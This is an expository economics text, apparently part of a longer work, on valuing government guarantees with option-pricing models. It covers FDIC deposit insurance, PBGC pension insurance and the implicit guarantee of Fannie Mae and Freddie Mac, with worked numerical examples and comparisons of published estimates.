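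*The valuation of FDIC deposit insurance using option-pricing estimates* (Marcus and Shaked, 1984), an early application of the model, suggested that the FDIC generally charged too much. But *Risk-Shifting by Federally Insured Commercial Banks* (Hovakimian and Kane, 1996) reports that Marcus and Shaked also found that the riskiest 5% of banks received almost the entire subsidy. A flat premium could therefore overcharge most banks and still leave the insurer exposed to a few very large losses. *Bank Deposit Insurance and Business Cycles* reports a similarly skewed pattern in estimates for 42 banks from 1987 to 1996.

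Ronn and Verma found that changes in the model's specification had little effect on its ranking of banks by risk. The model is therefore more reliable for dividing a given total premium among banks than for setting the total, which can more than double with a small change in the assumed closure rule.

A flat premium also rewards a bank for taking more risk, because the guarantee becomes more valuable while its price stays the same. Hovakimian and Kane looked for this effect at 124 US banks with traded shares between 1985 and 1994. On average, the banks did not gain by taking more risk, but the most indebted tenth did, although that result was statistically significant only at the looser 10% level. The sample left out banks with fewer than sixteen quarters of data, so it may have missed some that took large risks and failed early.

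### When regulators delay closure

Suppose an audit finds that the example bank's assets have fallen to $97. Closing the bank that day costs the insurer $3 and leaves the shareholders with nothing. If regulators instead let it run for another year at 5% volatility, the guarantee costs $3.82. The extra $0.82 goes to the shareholders, who would benefit from a recovery but have nothing more to lose. If the managers double the volatility to 10%, which economists call gambling for resurrection, the guarantee costs $5.61 and the shares are worth $2.61.

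Maude and Perraudin compare Merton's model with two in which regulators delay closure because failures disrupt the financial system. In one, the bank stays open as long as its shareholders are willing to cover its operating losses, which may be long after its assets have fallen below its debts. In the other, regulators subsidize the bank to keep it open even longer. They note that delay looks much the same whether regulators are too close to the banks or worried about the wider economy.

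The usual one-year term also leaves out some of the cost. Hovakimian and Kane, citing earlier work by the economist George Pennacchi, explain that a one-year model implicitly assumes that after every audit the insurer either resets the premium to a fair level or makes the bank restore its capital. If neither happens, a weak bank enters the next year with its insurance still underpriced, so one-year estimates understate the value of the guarantee.

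Ruud simulated 231 banks and bank holding companies, which held about 30% of the assets of insured institutions in 2004, using a five-year term. In the simulations, regulators audited once a year but closed a bank only when its debts reached 109% of its assets, a threshold Ruud took from actual losses in the early 1990s. Banks raised their asset volatility by 60% when they became undercapitalized. Expected losses over five years were $875 million before discounting, and the fair value of the guarantee was $1.2 billion. The fair value was about $4 billion when scaled up to all insured institutions.

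The assumption about gambling had a large effect on the result. The fair value for the sample was $451 million with no increase in volatility at weak banks and $1.7 billion with a doubling. Ruud chose a 60% increase because it produced a five-year failure rate of 2.06%, between the default rates that two credit-rating agencies had recorded for companies with similar ratings. This ties the frequency of failures to past experience but doesn't test the size of the losses, which also affects the cost to taxpayers.

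### Random audits and the cost of inspection

An insurer that can close a bank has more control than someone who has sold an ordinary put. If it could always value the bank's assets perfectly, and their value never jumped, it would close the bank as soon as the bank's capital ran out and lose nothing. But audits cost money, and Merton (1978), in *On the Cost of Deposit Insurance When There Are Surveillance Costs*, added both those costs and random audit dates to the model.

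Uncertainty about the date of a single audit has little effect on the cost of the guarantee in the running example. If the audit of the bank with $105 of assets is equally likely to come after six months or after eighteen, the average cost at 5% volatility is still about $0.45. The frequency of audits matters more. If the insurer audits every six months and the owners restore the $5 cushion each time, the guarantee costs $0.14 per half-year, or $0.28 a year. The second audit each year is worthwhile if it costs less than the $0.17 it saves per $100 of deposits.

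In Merton's 1978 model, depositors pay for audits by accepting lower interest, while shareholders pay for the put. Inspection can cost more than the losses it is meant to limit. Ruud estimated the FDIC's operating costs at about $4.5 billion over five years, slightly more than the $4 billion fair value of the guarantee.

### When the insurance fund runs out

Merton's formula assumes that the insurer always pays, but an insurance fund holds money equal to only a small fraction of the deposits it covers. *The Implied Bank Insurance Fund Under Credit Risk*, by Episcopos, therefore values the fund's promise as a "vulnerable" put, an option whose seller may default. Subtracting this value from that of an ordinary put gives the value of the unfunded part of the guarantee, which surviving banks or taxpayers would have to cover.

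Suppose a $5 fund backs the example bank. The fund can cover any shortfall until the bank's assets fall below $95, so its guarantee is worth a put with a strike of $100 minus a put with a strike of $95. At 5% asset volatility, that is $0.45 − $0.04 = $0.41, or about 91% of the value of the full guarantee. At 10%, it is $2.06 − $0.83 = $1.23, or about 60%. The unfunded part grows about twentyfold, from $0.04 to $0.83, so a fund that looks nearly sufficient in a calm year may leave a large share of the cost to others in a bad one.

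Episcopos also lets the fund's balance fluctuate along with the bank's assets, and applies the model to forty large bank holding companies at the end of 2000. The model requires estimates of the fund's volatility and its correlation with bank shares, and both are shaky. The fund's volatility was 3.7% from 1934 to 1980 and 34.9% from 1981 to 1994, and Episcopos uses a long-run figure of 16%. The correlation of 0.5 comes from 1992 to 2000, when the fund and bank shares were both recovering, so it can't show how closely they would move together in a crisis.

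### Estimates from credit spreads

Duffie, Jarrow and colleagues (2003), in *Market Pricing of Deposit Insurance*, avoid having to estimate a bank's assets. They start with its credit spread, the extra interest that investors demand on its uninsured debt. That spread is roughly the risk-neutral probability of failure in a year multiplied by the share of their money that bondholders would then lose. The insurer faces the same probability of failure but a different loss, so:

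fair premium ≈ credit spread × (insurer's loss rate ÷ bondholders' loss rate)

If the spread is 80 basis points and a failure would cost bondholders 50% and the insurer 20%, the fair premium is 80 × 0.20/0.50 = 32 basis points.

For 2002, this method gave fair premiums as high as 64 basis points, when most banks were paying between 0 and 3. Flanagan, Kim and colleagues (2025) report these figures in *How Do Government Guarantees Affect Deposit Supply?* and explain that the FDIC had charged most banks nothing since 1996 because its fund had reached the target Congress set. Moderate errors in the assumed loss rates could not explain such a wide gap for the riskiest banks.

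Credit spreads reflect any danger that bondholders worry about, including a sudden collapse to which Merton's formula assigns almost no probability. But spreads will be too low if investors expect the government to rescue bondholders too, and too high if the bonds are hard to sell. Illiquidity affects share prices less, but an expected rescue distorts them as well, as the choice of ρ shows.

### Stablecoins and the supply of deposits

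Acker and Jacewitz, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, used Merton's formula to price insurance that doesn't yet exist, a guarantee for four stablecoins. Stablecoins are digital tokens whose issuers promise to redeem them at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The issuers have no traded shares, so Acker and Jacewitz inferred asset volatility from the coins' market prices. The annualized cost of a 90-day guarantee ranged from almost zero to nearly 13 cents per dollar and jumped for most issuers during the banking turmoil of March 2023. The average was about 3.2 cents, compared with the 0.025 to 0.42 cents that the FDIC charged banks.

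Thin capital explains part of the difference. The issuers' capital averaged 0.9% of assets, compared with about 9.5% at banks. But at that level of capital, the formula produces 320 basis points only if the assets have a volatility of about 6% a year, which seems high for issuers who report keeping 80% to 100% of their reserves in cash, short-term Treasury securities and similar assets. Some of the movement in coin prices probably comes from sudden buying and selling by traders, in which case the estimates overstate the risk of the reserves. The estimates could also understate that risk, because the issuers report their own balance sheets and have no duty to have them audited.

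Flanagan and colleagues used the put model to predict how banks respond to underpriced insurance. A riskier bank gets more value from each insured dollar, so it should try to attract more deposits. In data on US banks from 1986 to 2023, banks whose share of bad loans was one standard deviation higher had 1.7% more deposits, and a larger proportion of their deposits was insured. They also paid slightly higher interest on large insured deposits.

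A second test, designed to isolate the effect of bad loans from other causes, estimated the increase in deposits at 16.1%. The size of the effect is very uncertain, given the gap between 1.7% and 16.1%, but both tests suggest that the insurer's exposure grows as banks become riskier. An estimate that raises asset volatility but holds deposits fixed would miss that part of the cost.

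## Valuing federal pension insurance

In 2003 the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), the US agency that insures company pensions, took over the pension plan of Bethlehem Steel, a bankrupt steelmaker. In its last filing, Bethlehem had reported that the plan's assets covered 84% of its liabilities. At the takeover they covered only 45%, and the PBGC became responsible for $3.7 billion of the $4.3 billion shortfall. *The Risk Exposure of the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation* (Kiska, Lucas and Phaup 2005), a CBO study, uses the case to show how quickly a plan can deteriorate as the company sponsoring it approaches bankruptcy.

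### Two conditions for a payout

Congress created the PBGC in 1974, partly because the failure of the carmaker Studebaker had left many workers with sharply reduced pensions. The agency insures defined-benefit plans, which promise a pension based on pay and years of service. In *Technical Review Panel for the Pension Insurance Modeling System (PIMS)*, Mitchell, Geczy and colleagues (2013) report that the agency covered almost 33 million people in about 24,000 single-employer plans. Companies paid it $42 a year per person, plus $9 for every $1,000 by which a plan's assets fell short of its vested benefits. The agency insured pensions only up to $57,477 a year for someone who retired at 65. A separate program covers plans that several employers run jointly, but the valuations below concern single-employer plans.

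By law, the PBGC can pay only from its premiums, its investment income, the assets of failed plans and whatever it recovers from bankrupt sponsors. It has no claim on the Treasury. The studies below nevertheless assume that Congress would cover any shortfall, so their estimates include the value of an implicit guarantee.

The PBGC loses money only if a sponsor goes bankrupt while its plan is underfunded, meaning that the plan's assets are worth less than the pensions it owes. Recessions tend to produce both conditions at once, because more companies fail, falling share prices shrink the plans' assets, and falling interest rates raise the present value of the pensions.

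Suppose booms and recessions are equally likely. In a boom, 1% of sponsors fail and their plans are fully funded. In a recession, 5% fail and their plans are $30 short for every $100 of pensions. Multiplying the average failure rate by the average shortfall gives 3% × $15 = $0.45. The true expected loss is 0.5 × 5% × $30 = $0.75, because more sponsors fail when plans are short. If the risk-neutral probability of a recession is 65%, the same as for a fall in the earlier stock-market example, the market value is 0.65 × 5% × $30, or about $0.98.

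### An option to exchange assets for liabilities

In Merton's model of deposit insurance, the insurer knows in advance how much the bank will owe on the audit date. The present value of pensions is less predictable because it changes with long-term interest rates. A bankrupt sponsor gives the PBGC the plan's assets, whatever they are worth that day, and in exchange the PBGC takes over the insured pensions. Van Binsbergen and colleagues therefore value the insurance as an exchange option, the right to swap one risky asset for another.

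The value of this option depends on the ratio of the plan's assets, A, to its liabilities, L. If their volatilities are σ_A and σ_L and the correlation between them is ρ, the volatility of the ratio is σ, where:

σ² = σ_A² + σ_L² − 2ρσ_Aσ_L

If assets have a volatility of 12% and liabilities 15%, the ratio between them has a volatility of 15% when their correlation is 0.4 and 21% when it is −0.2. Long-term bonds help stabilize the ratio because they gain value when interest rates fall, as pension liabilities do. Shares stabilize it poorly. In monthly data from 2000 to 2012, their returns had a correlation of about −0.3 with returns on ten-year bonds.

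Suppose the PBGC insures a fraction K of the liabilities and the sponsor goes bankrupt after s years. If no money enters or leaves the plan before then, the value today of the agency's payment is:

p(s) = KL × Φ(−d2) − A × Φ(−d1)

d1 = [ln(A/KL) + σ²s/2] / (σ√s)

d2 = d1 − σ√s

This is Merton's formula with insured pensions in place of deposits and the volatility of the ratio in place of asset volatility. Van Binsbergen and colleagues also adjust A and L for expected contributions, newly earned benefits and payments to retired workers.

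Suppose a pension plan has $90 of assets and $100 of liabilities, and the PBGC insures 90% of the liabilities. The assets exactly cover the insured pensions, so an immediate bankruptcy would cost the agency nothing. A bankruptcy in five years has a present cost of $12.00 if the volatility of the ratio of assets to liabilities is 15%, and $16.70 if it is 21%.

### When a plan ends

The formula still needs a bankruptcy date, and early option models of pension insurance assumed one. Marcus (1987), in *Corporate Pension Policy and the Value of PBGC Insurance*, let the date depend on the company's circumstances and compared two rules for ending a plan.

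Under one rule, a solvent company could voluntarily transfer its pension obligations to the federal insurer by giving up the plan's assets plus 30% of the company's net worth. The law at the time seemed to permit this, but a 1981 settlement suggested that a company could do it only once. A company would therefore wait until the exchange was very profitable. In Marcus's base case, if the plan's assets and the 30% contribution together just equaled the value of the pensions, the option to make this exchange was worth 18% of that value. The company would use the option only once their total had fallen to 61% of the value of the pensions.

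In practice, almost all companies that ended underfunded plans were bankrupt. Under Marcus's alternative rule, the plan ends when the company's value first falls to the present value of its debts. That date depends on how both values move randomly over time.

Marcus applied the two rules to 87 of the largest US companies, using 1982 data. The insurance was worth $6.7 billion to $20.6 billion with voluntary termination and $5.6 billion to $22.0 billion with termination only at bankruptcy. The ranges reflect different interest rates and different assumptions about how companies adjust their contributions. They overlap almost completely, although Marcus had expected the two rules to give upper and lower bounds on the true value. Assumptions about contributions therefore matter at least as much as the rule. At 1982 interest rates, the underfunded plans had a total shortfall of only $0.5 billion,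 so most of the insurance's value came from the possibility that plans would deteriorate later.

Marcus's bankruptcy model underestimates the cost of the insurance because it gives the PBGC any surplus in a failed company's plan. In one version, this made the insurance's value negative for 16 of the 87 companies. *The Value of Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation Insurance* (Pennacchi and Lewis, 1994) corrected this by valuing the guarantee as a put that pays only if the sponsor is bankrupt and the plan is underfunded. If a failed company's plan is equally likely to be $20 short or $20 in surplus, Marcus's model gives an average cost of zero, while the put gives $10.

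Hsieh, Chen and Ferris (1994), in *The Valuation of PBGC Insurance Premiums Using an Option Pricing Model*, compared the premiums that 176 sponsors paid with the option value of their insurance. The 22 sponsors with underfunded plans paid much less than their insurance was worth. The other 154 also appeared to pay too little, but the difference was not statistically significant. The subsidy went mainly to a minority of risky sponsors, as it did with deposit insurance.

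### CBO's simulation of sponsors and plans

Kiska and colleagues built a simulation for CBO that could handle more of the program's rules than a formula could. Their data covered 1,179 listed companies, mostly as of the end of 2003, and they multiplied the results by 1.14 to represent all insured plans. For each company, the model tracks the market value of the company's assets, its debts, and the pension plan's assets and liabilities.

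As in the bank models, share prices and share volatility provide the starting value and volatility of the company's assets. The simulation then generates many possible futures for the stock market and for each company. A fall in the market reduces the value of both the companies and their pension funds, so bankruptcies and pension shortfalls tend to coincide. A simulated company goes bankrupt when its assets fall to 70% of its debts. Kiska and colleagues adjusted the model until its default rates were close to the historical rates for companies with similar credit ratings.

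While a company remains healthy, it must pay extra into an underfunded plan. Those payments stop when the company's assets fall to 72% of its debts, just before bankruptcy. At bankruptcy, the model raises the plan's liabilities by 20% to reflect costs such as early retirement, and assumes that the PBGC recovers 7% of the shortfall from the company. If a plan has $80 of assets and $100 of reported liabilities, the liabilities rise to $120 and the shortfall is $40. The PBGC recovers $2.80 of that and loses $37.20.

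The model subtracts the value of the premiums from the value of these losses. The table shows the results for plans that had not yet failed.

| Period | Net cost at Treasury rates ($ billions) | Net cost at market value ($ billions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 32.4 | 63.4 | 2.0 |
| 15 years | 45.8 | 95.7 | 2.1 |
| 20 years | 55.0 | 118.6 | 2.2 |

The PBGC had also accumulated a deficit of $23.3 billion from plans that had failed or soon would, which brought the ten-year total to $86.7 billion at market value. Kiska and colleagues explain that market risk is probably a larger share of the cost of pension insurance than of many other federal programs, because a weak economy increases the number of bankruptcies and the size of pension shortfalls.

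To break even at market value over ten years, the PBGC would have had to charge premiums 6.5 times as high, assuming no company left the system in response. The flat charge would have risen from $19 to $123.50 per person, and the extra charge from $9 to $58.50 per $1,000 of underfunding. A smaller increase in the flat charge, to $30, would have saved only $1.8 billion.

Raising the average premium would not have removed the subsidies between companies. Premiums for the third of companies with the most volatile assets would have had to rise to 10.6 times their existing level to bring the cost per dollar of pensions down to that of the safest third.

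Limiting shares to 30% of plan assets, instead of the usual 70% or so, would have saved $9.9 billion, about 16% of the ten-year cost. In the exchange-option formula, the limit lowers the volatility of the ratio of assets to liabilities. Higher premiums raise the agency's revenue but do little to reduce its risk of a very large loss.

Kiska and colleagues expected claims of about $49 billion between 2004 and 2014. They estimated a more than 40% chance that claims would be $15 billion or less and a 10% chance that they would exceed $120 billion. A decade of low claims would therefore have been consistent with their estimates.

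The estimate depends heavily on the volatility of company assets. Lowering volatility by 20% cut the ten-year cost from $63.4 billion to $32.9 billion, and raising it by 20% increased the cost to $98.6 billion. Assuming that companies go bankrupt when their assets fall to 75% of their debts, instead of 70%, added $17.3 billion. The model also leaves out random changes in the value of companies' debts, such as those from interest rates. Pennacchi and Lewis included these changes, and Kiska and colleagues acknowledge that omitting them lowers the estimated cost.

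### A valuation from credit spreads

Van Binsbergen and colleagues used data from 2010 and 2011 on 1,601 plans, which held 90% of all single-employer pension liabilities. They did not model each sponsor's assets and debts. Instead, they inferred the chance of bankruptcy from credit spreads, using the same relationship that Duffie and colleagues applied to banks:

λ = credit spread ÷ (1 − recovery rate)

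The default intensity, λ, is roughly the risk-neutral probability of default within a year, and the recovery rate is the share of their money that bondholders get back after a default. At the baseline recovery rate of 65%, a spread of 0.7 percentage points implies a default intensity of 2% a year.

The guarantee's value is the cost of a bankruptcy at each possible date, weighted by the risk-neutral probability of bankruptcy at that date:

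V = ∫ f(s) p(s) ds, with f(s) = λe^(−λs) if the default intensity is constant

For the example plan with $90 of assets, a ratio volatility of 15% and a default intensity of 2%, the guarantee is worth about $2.00 over ten years, $5.00 over twenty and $8.20 over thirty, before premiums. Its value rises quickly because a later bankruptcy gives the plan's assets more time to fall relative to its liabilities. The value would rise more slowly for a real plan that pays benefits and shrinks over time.

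Van Binsbergen and colleagues could match credit ratings to plans for only 768 of the sponsors. They estimated the other sponsors' ratings from each plan's size, funding, and mix of retired and active workers. These characteristics explained only about 16% of the variation in the known ratings, so the default probabilities for more than half the plans are rough guesses.

Van Binsbergen and colleagues also revalued the pensions. Plans had discounted their liabilities at an average of 6.6%, based on corporate bond yields, and reported a combined surplus of about $20 billion. The researchers argued that pensions the government takes over should be treated as default-free, so they discounted them at the Treasury yields of July 2013. This increased total liabilities from $1.93 trillion to $3.22 trillion and turned the surplus into a shortfall of $1.27 trillion.

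In the baseline, insurance for the sample was worth $346.2 billion. Dividing by 0.9 to include the missing plans and subtracting $27 billion for future premiums gives $357.7 billion. The next table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the sample figure.

| Assumption | Baseline | Alternatives | Insurance value ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average duration of the pensions | 15 years | 12 or 18 years | 230.7 or 490.6 |
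| Bondholders' recovery rate | 65% | 50% or 80% | 282.5 or 447.2 |
| Share of liabilities insured | 90% | 80% or 100% | 244.8 or 458.5 |
| Volatility of the funding ratio | Estimated for each plan | 30% lower or higher | 295.5 or 406.9 |

Duration, a measure of how far in the future the pensions fall due, matters most because it determines how much a lower discount rate increases the liabilities. Changing it by three years changes total liabilities by about 10% but the value of the insurance by at least a third.

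The formula assumes that a sponsor's default is unrelated to its plan's funding. In the earlier example of booms and recessions, that assumption would mean multiplying a risk-neutral default probability of 3.6% by a risk-neutral average shortfall of $19.50. The result is $0.70, but the correct value is about $0.98. Van Binsbergen and colleagues therefore consider their estimate a lower bound.

That conclusion is too strong, because other choices push the estimate up. Van Binsbergen and colleagues took the 65% recovery rate from senior secured debt, and a lower rate would reduce the default probabilities they infer from the same spreads. They also attributed the whole spread to default, although Falkenheim and Kiska's breakdown of bond yields shows that part of it compensates investors for illiquidity. The formula does not account for sponsors contributing more when their plans' funding worsens.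 They addressed this only roughly, with the test that lowers volatility by 30%.

### Why one total is three times the other

The estimate of $357.7 billion is about three times CBO's twenty-year figure of $118.6 billion. CBO counted only plans that would fail within that period, while van Binsbergen and colleagues set no end date. Extending CBO's period from ten years to twenty added 87% to the cost, so a longer horizon could explain much of the difference.

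The size of the measured shortfall appears to matter even more. Van Binsbergen and colleagues divide each result by the corresponding shortfall and get 32% for CBO and 28% for their own estimate. But for CBO, they divide a cost for all insured plans by a shortfall of $369 billion for listed companies only. Scaling that shortfall up by the same factor of 1.14 gives $421 billion, which makes the insurance worth 28% of the shortfall in both studies.

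The shortfalls differ mainly because the studies measured liabilities differently, and much less because the plans changed between 2003 and 2011. CBO took liabilities from company accounts and added 20%. Adding 20% to the liabilities that plans reported in 2010 and 2011 would have produced a shortfall of about $366 billion, which is less than CBO's. Discounting at Treasury yields, as the newer study did, produced a shortfall of $1.27 trillion. This comparison is rough because company accounts and pension filings follow different rules, but it suggests that the newer estimate would have been far smaller with CBO's measure of liabilities.

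The two estimates match at 28% partly by coincidence. The longer horizon raises the newer estimate, while the assumption that default is unrelated to funding lowers it. CBO also matched its default rates to history and then adjusted for market risk, while the newer estimate uses credit spreads, which already include investors' charge for that risk. Neither study ran its model on the other's data, so the effect of each difference remains uncertain.

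### The PBGC's own model

The PBGC makes its own projections with the Pension Insurance Modeling System (PIMS). PIMS simulates many paths for the economy and follows individual companies and their pension plans along each. It estimates each company's chance of bankruptcy with a statistical model and calculates what its plan owes from detailed data on workers and benefit rules. The PBGC then discounts the results at the 30-year Treasury yields projected for each path and averages them across paths.

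This procedure leaves out the charge for market risk. PIMS lets pension investments grow at their expected returns, which include a reward for risk, and then discounts them at the risk-free rate. With CBO's assumptions of a 7% return on shares and a 3.5% risk-free rate, $100 of shares would grow to an average of $197 in ten years, which has a present value of $139, so a pension plan would appear $39 richer merely because it held shares. Van Binsbergen and colleagues point out that the PBGC could correct this by letting assets grow at the risk-free rate on average while keeping their volatility.

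The PBGC's projections were far lower than the market-value estimates. In 2004, PIMS projected an average deficit of $29.9 billion for 2014, only $6.5 billion more than the agency's existing deficit. CBO's ten-year estimate of new costs was $63.4 billion at market value and $32.4 billion at Treasury rates, so the charge for market risk accounts for only about half the gap between the $63.4 billion estimate and the PBGC's $6.5 billion increase. The figures are also not strictly comparable, because the PBGC's projection is in 2014 dollars and includes returns on the agency's own investments.

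In 2012, the PBGC projected an average deficit of $32 billion for 2022, in present value, with a 15% chance of a surplus larger than $1 billion. The program did later move into surplus. The $32 billion figure, too, covers only ten years, and it includes the existing deficit, which was $29.1 billion in 2012. Comparing it with $357.7 billion therefore greatly exaggerates the effect of option pricing alone.

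CBO's comparison isolates that effect better because it uses the same projected cash flows for both figures. Lucas (2013), in *Joint Risk of DB Pension Underfunding and Sponsor Termination*, cites it as evidence that option-based valuation roughly doubles the measured cost. Mitchell and colleagues, whose panel of outside experts reviewed PIMS, repeat the finding. Neither adds independent evidence, and Lucas co-wrote the CBO study. The doubling is sensitive to the extra return that CBO assumed investors require for holding shares. The PBGC told the panel that it had done a similar analysis internally but not published it.

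Lucas describes the insurance as a compound put, because one option depends on the company's assets and another on the plan's. Standard option formulas cannot value it accurately, and van Binsbergen and colleagues could use one only by assuming the company and plan conditions are unrelated. Lucas recommends adding option pricing to PIMS, which already models benefits and workforces in much more detail than CBO could. The panel agreed that PIMS should include option pricing, but considered the model the best available for projecting the agency's risks. The panel also suggested improvements that would affect average payouts as well, such as allowing for unexpected changes in lifespans and a wider range of plan investments.

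Option pricing also changes the advice on how the PBGC should invest. The agency loses most on its guarantees when share prices fall, so holding shares adds to that risk. Lucas explains that to hedge against future failures, it would need investments that gain when the market falls, such as put options on a stock index.

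## Valuing the implicit guarantee of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Before September 2008, investors in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to guess whether the government guaranteed the companies' debts at all, whereas with federal pension insurance they only had to guess whether Congress would top up a fund that the law had created. Congress had set up the two mortgage companies to bring more money into home lending, but private shareholders owned them. No statute promised to repay their debts, and every prospectus for their securities stated that the government did not back them. Investors still lent to them at lower rates than they charged any other privately owned company.

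The companies borrowed to buy mortgages. They also pooled mortgages into securities, which they guaranteed against default and sold to investors. At the end of 2000 they owed $1.07 trillion and had guaranteed another $1.28 trillion of securities that others held. Lucas and McDonald (2006) describe them as bearing all the credit risk on about half of an $8 trillion market.

Investors had reasons to expect the government to rescue Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. *Federal Subsidies and the Housing GSEs*, a 2001 CBO study by Lucas and Phaup, lists the companies' legal privileges. The Treasury could lend each of them $2.25 billion, they paid no state or local income tax, and federally chartered banks could hold unlimited amounts of their debt. An investor might conclude that the government would not have waived its usual safeguards for a risky security. Officials continued to deny that there was an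 implicit guarantee. Treasury Secretary John Snow did so twice before Congress in 2003, according to Passmore (2005) in *The GSE Implicit Subsidy and the Value of Government Ambiguity*.

The companies decided how much use to make of this expectation, because they chose how much to borrow. In 1999 Fannie Mae earned an average of 7.08% on its mortgages and paid 6.18% on its debt, so borrowing more was profitable. In 1990 the two companies had about 25 cents of debt for each dollar of securities they guaranteed for other investors, and by 2000 they had 83 cents.

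### The funding-advantage method

The most direct way to value the guarantee is to measure how much it saved the companies in interest. An analyst compares their borrowing rate with the rate a similar private firm pays, multiplies the gap by the amount of debt, and converts the yearly savings to a present value.

Suppose a company owes $100 billion at 6.0%, while a similar firm without government backing pays 6.4%. The gap of 0.4 percentage points, or 40 basis points, saves the company $400 million a year. Discounted at 6%, that saving is worth $2.23 billion if it lasts seven years and $6.67 billion ($400 million ÷ 0.06) if it lasts forever.

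The next table gives the value in billions of dollars for other gaps and periods.

| Borrowing gap | 1 year | 7 years | 25 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 basis points | 0.24 | 1.40 | 3.20 | 4.17 |
| 40 basis points | 0.38 | 2.23 | 5.11 | 6.67 |
| 55 basis points | 0.52 | 3.07 | 7.03 | 9.17 |

The largest value is almost forty times the smallest, although the debt is $100 billion throughout.

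Lucas and Phaup estimated the gap at 47 basis points for long-term debt and 15 for short-term debt. They treated 80% of the debt as long-term, which gives an average of 0.8 × 47 + 0.2 × 15, or about 41 basis points. They applied this average to new borrowing and to debt that replaced maturing mortgages, so each year's estimate covers only the benefit the companies locked in that year. In 2000 that borrowing came to $375 billion, including the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of cooperative lenders with similar privileges. A gap of 41 basis points saved them $1.54 billion in the first year and smaller amounts later as borrowers repaid their mortgages. The present value of these savings was $8.8 billion.

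The subsidy to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac alone was $10.6 billion in 2000. About $6 billion came from their debt, a little under $4 billion from the securities they guaranteed, and $1 billion from tax and regulatory exemptions.

### The comparison firm

Nobody could observe what interest rates the two companies would have paid without government backing. Standard & Poor's rated their risk to the government AA−, and a 1996 Treasury study assumed a rating of A. Lucas and Phaup compared the companies' rates with those on bonds from 70 large financial firms. Only eight of those firms were rated in the AA range, and they issued too few comparable bonds to give a reliable estimate of the gap on their own. Relying mostly on A-rated firms probably made the estimated gap too wide.

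The average gap of 41 basis points had a large standard error, 15 basis points. Changing the gap by that much raised or lowered the estimated 2000 subsidy to all three enterprises, $13.6 billion, by $3.2 billion. The comparison firms were banks and similar institutions, some of which had deposit insurance. If investors expected the government to rescue large banks too, the gap measured only how much more support they expected for the mortgage companies.

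The companies disputed how much of their debt was long-term. They often issued short-term debt and used swaps, contracts that exchange one kind of interest payment for another, to fix their rate for longer, and they argued that this debt earned only the 15-basis-point advantage. Short-term debt made up 41% of Fannie Mae's borrowing and 49% of Freddie Mac's in 1999. If 45% of all debt had a 15-point advantage, the average would fall to about 33 basis points. Lucas and Phaup replied that the companies would hardly have accepted 15 points when they could have gained 47 by issuing long-term bonds.

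The gap also varied over time. In a panic, investors bought government debt and anything they regarded as close to it, so the companies' advantage grew and they borrowed more. Lucas and Phaup used a simple average for 1995 to 1999, which they acknowledged probably understated the benefit because it gave no extra weight to the periods when the companies borrowed most.

### How much of the gap is liquidity

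Part of the gap arose because the companies' bonds were easy to sell, rather than because of protection from default. If this liquidity accounts for 15 of the 40 basis points in the example, protection from default saves the companies $250 million a year instead of $400 million.

The companies said that they had earned their liquidity through efficient operations. Lucas and Phaup attributed it mainly to the implicit guarantee and pointed out that the large banks in the comparison also had good reason to make their bonds easy to trade. Their reply is fair, but it doesn't show that liquidity costs taxpayers anything when a company fails. Lucas and McDonald (2010), in *Valuing Government Guarantees*, suggest that the treatment of liquidity should depend on what is being estimated. It belongs in an estimate of what the government is giving away, because other financial firms would pay for the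 same privileges, but probably not in an estimate of default losses.

### How long the benefit lasts

Lucas and Phaup's main estimate covers each year's mortgages until borrowers repay them, after about seven years on average. But the companies normally replaced old mortgages with new ones. If the growth in their debt in 2000 was permanent, the benefit from that debt was worth $14.6 billion instead of $8.8 billion. CBO's *Updated Estimates of the Subsidies to the Housing GSEs* put the total for the three enterprises at $23 billion in 2003, or twice that if that year's growth was permanent.

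Passmore valued the companies' whole business instead of one year's additions to it. He estimated a gap of about 40 basis points, almost the same as CBO's, which saved the companies about $5.6 billion a year on their $1.4 trillion of debt. He projected the savings over 25 years in 1,998 simulations and discounted them at the higher rate that shareholders require. The median value, which also included the benefits from guaranteed securities and tax exemptions, was $149 billion, and 80% of the results fell between $122 billion and $182 billion.

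Much of that total depends on the assumed growth rate. At an illustrative discount rate of 10%, savings of $5.6 billion a year for 25 years are worth $51 billion. If the savings grow by 8.5% a year, Passmore's long-run rate for the mortgage market, they are worth about $108 billion. But 8.5% growth for 25 years would raise the companies' debt more than sevenfold, to over $10 trillion. The 8.5% was the average of the previous ten years, a short record for a 25-year projection.

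### Who received the benefit

Lower borrowing costs could help home buyers, the companies' shareholders, or both. The usual way to estimate the split is to compare rates on mortgages that the companies could buy with rates on "jumbo" mortgages, which were too large for them to buy legally. Lucas and Phaup found a difference of 22 basis points and added 3 because the Federal Home Loan Banks made jumbo mortgages slightly cheaper too. They concluded that $6.7 billion of the $10.6 billion reached borrowers in 2000 and the companies kept $3.9 billion.

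Passmore allowed for other differences between the two kinds of mortgage and estimated that the companies lowered rates by only about 7 basis points, which saved a typical borrower $63 a year after tax. In his median estimates, home buyers received $33 billion of the $149 billion, and shareholders kept $79 billion, about two-thirds of the companies' stock market value. Much of the rest returned to the government in taxes.

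Fannie Mae objected that it should get credit for lowering rates on all mortgages, including those held by other lenders. Lucas and Phaup excluded those mortgages because the other lenders, not Fannie Mae, bore the cost of the lower rates. Replying to Fannie Mae's criticisms, CBO argued that an equally selective set of corrections would have made the subsidy much larger.

The division of the benefit matters for risk as well as fairness. According to Lucas and Phaup's figures, the companies kept 16 basis points on each dollar of debt but only 5 on each dollar of securities they guaranteed for others. This gave them a reason to hold more mortgages themselves, which exposed them to changes in interest rates as well as defaults.

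### Modeling the companies' assets and default

The option method estimates what taxpayers might have to pay. Like Merton's model of deposit insurance, it treats the guarantee as a put option on the company's assets. Lucas and McDonald inferred the value and volatility of those assets from the companies' shares at the end of 2005, when both reported strong finances.

Suppose a company has $100 of debt and its shares are worth $8 with a volatility of 30%. Its assets appear to be worth $108, with a volatility of about 2.2%. Merton's formula gives the following values for a one-year guarantee.

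| Assets per $100 of debt | Asset volatility | Value of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| $108 | 2.2% | Less than $0.001 |
| $101 | 2.2% | $0.47 |
| $101 | 8.8% | $3.05 |

For a healthy company, a one-year guarantee is worth almost nothing. Nearly all of a guarantee's value comes from the possibility that the company deteriorates over many years and then becomes riskier, and ordinary share prices provide little information about either.

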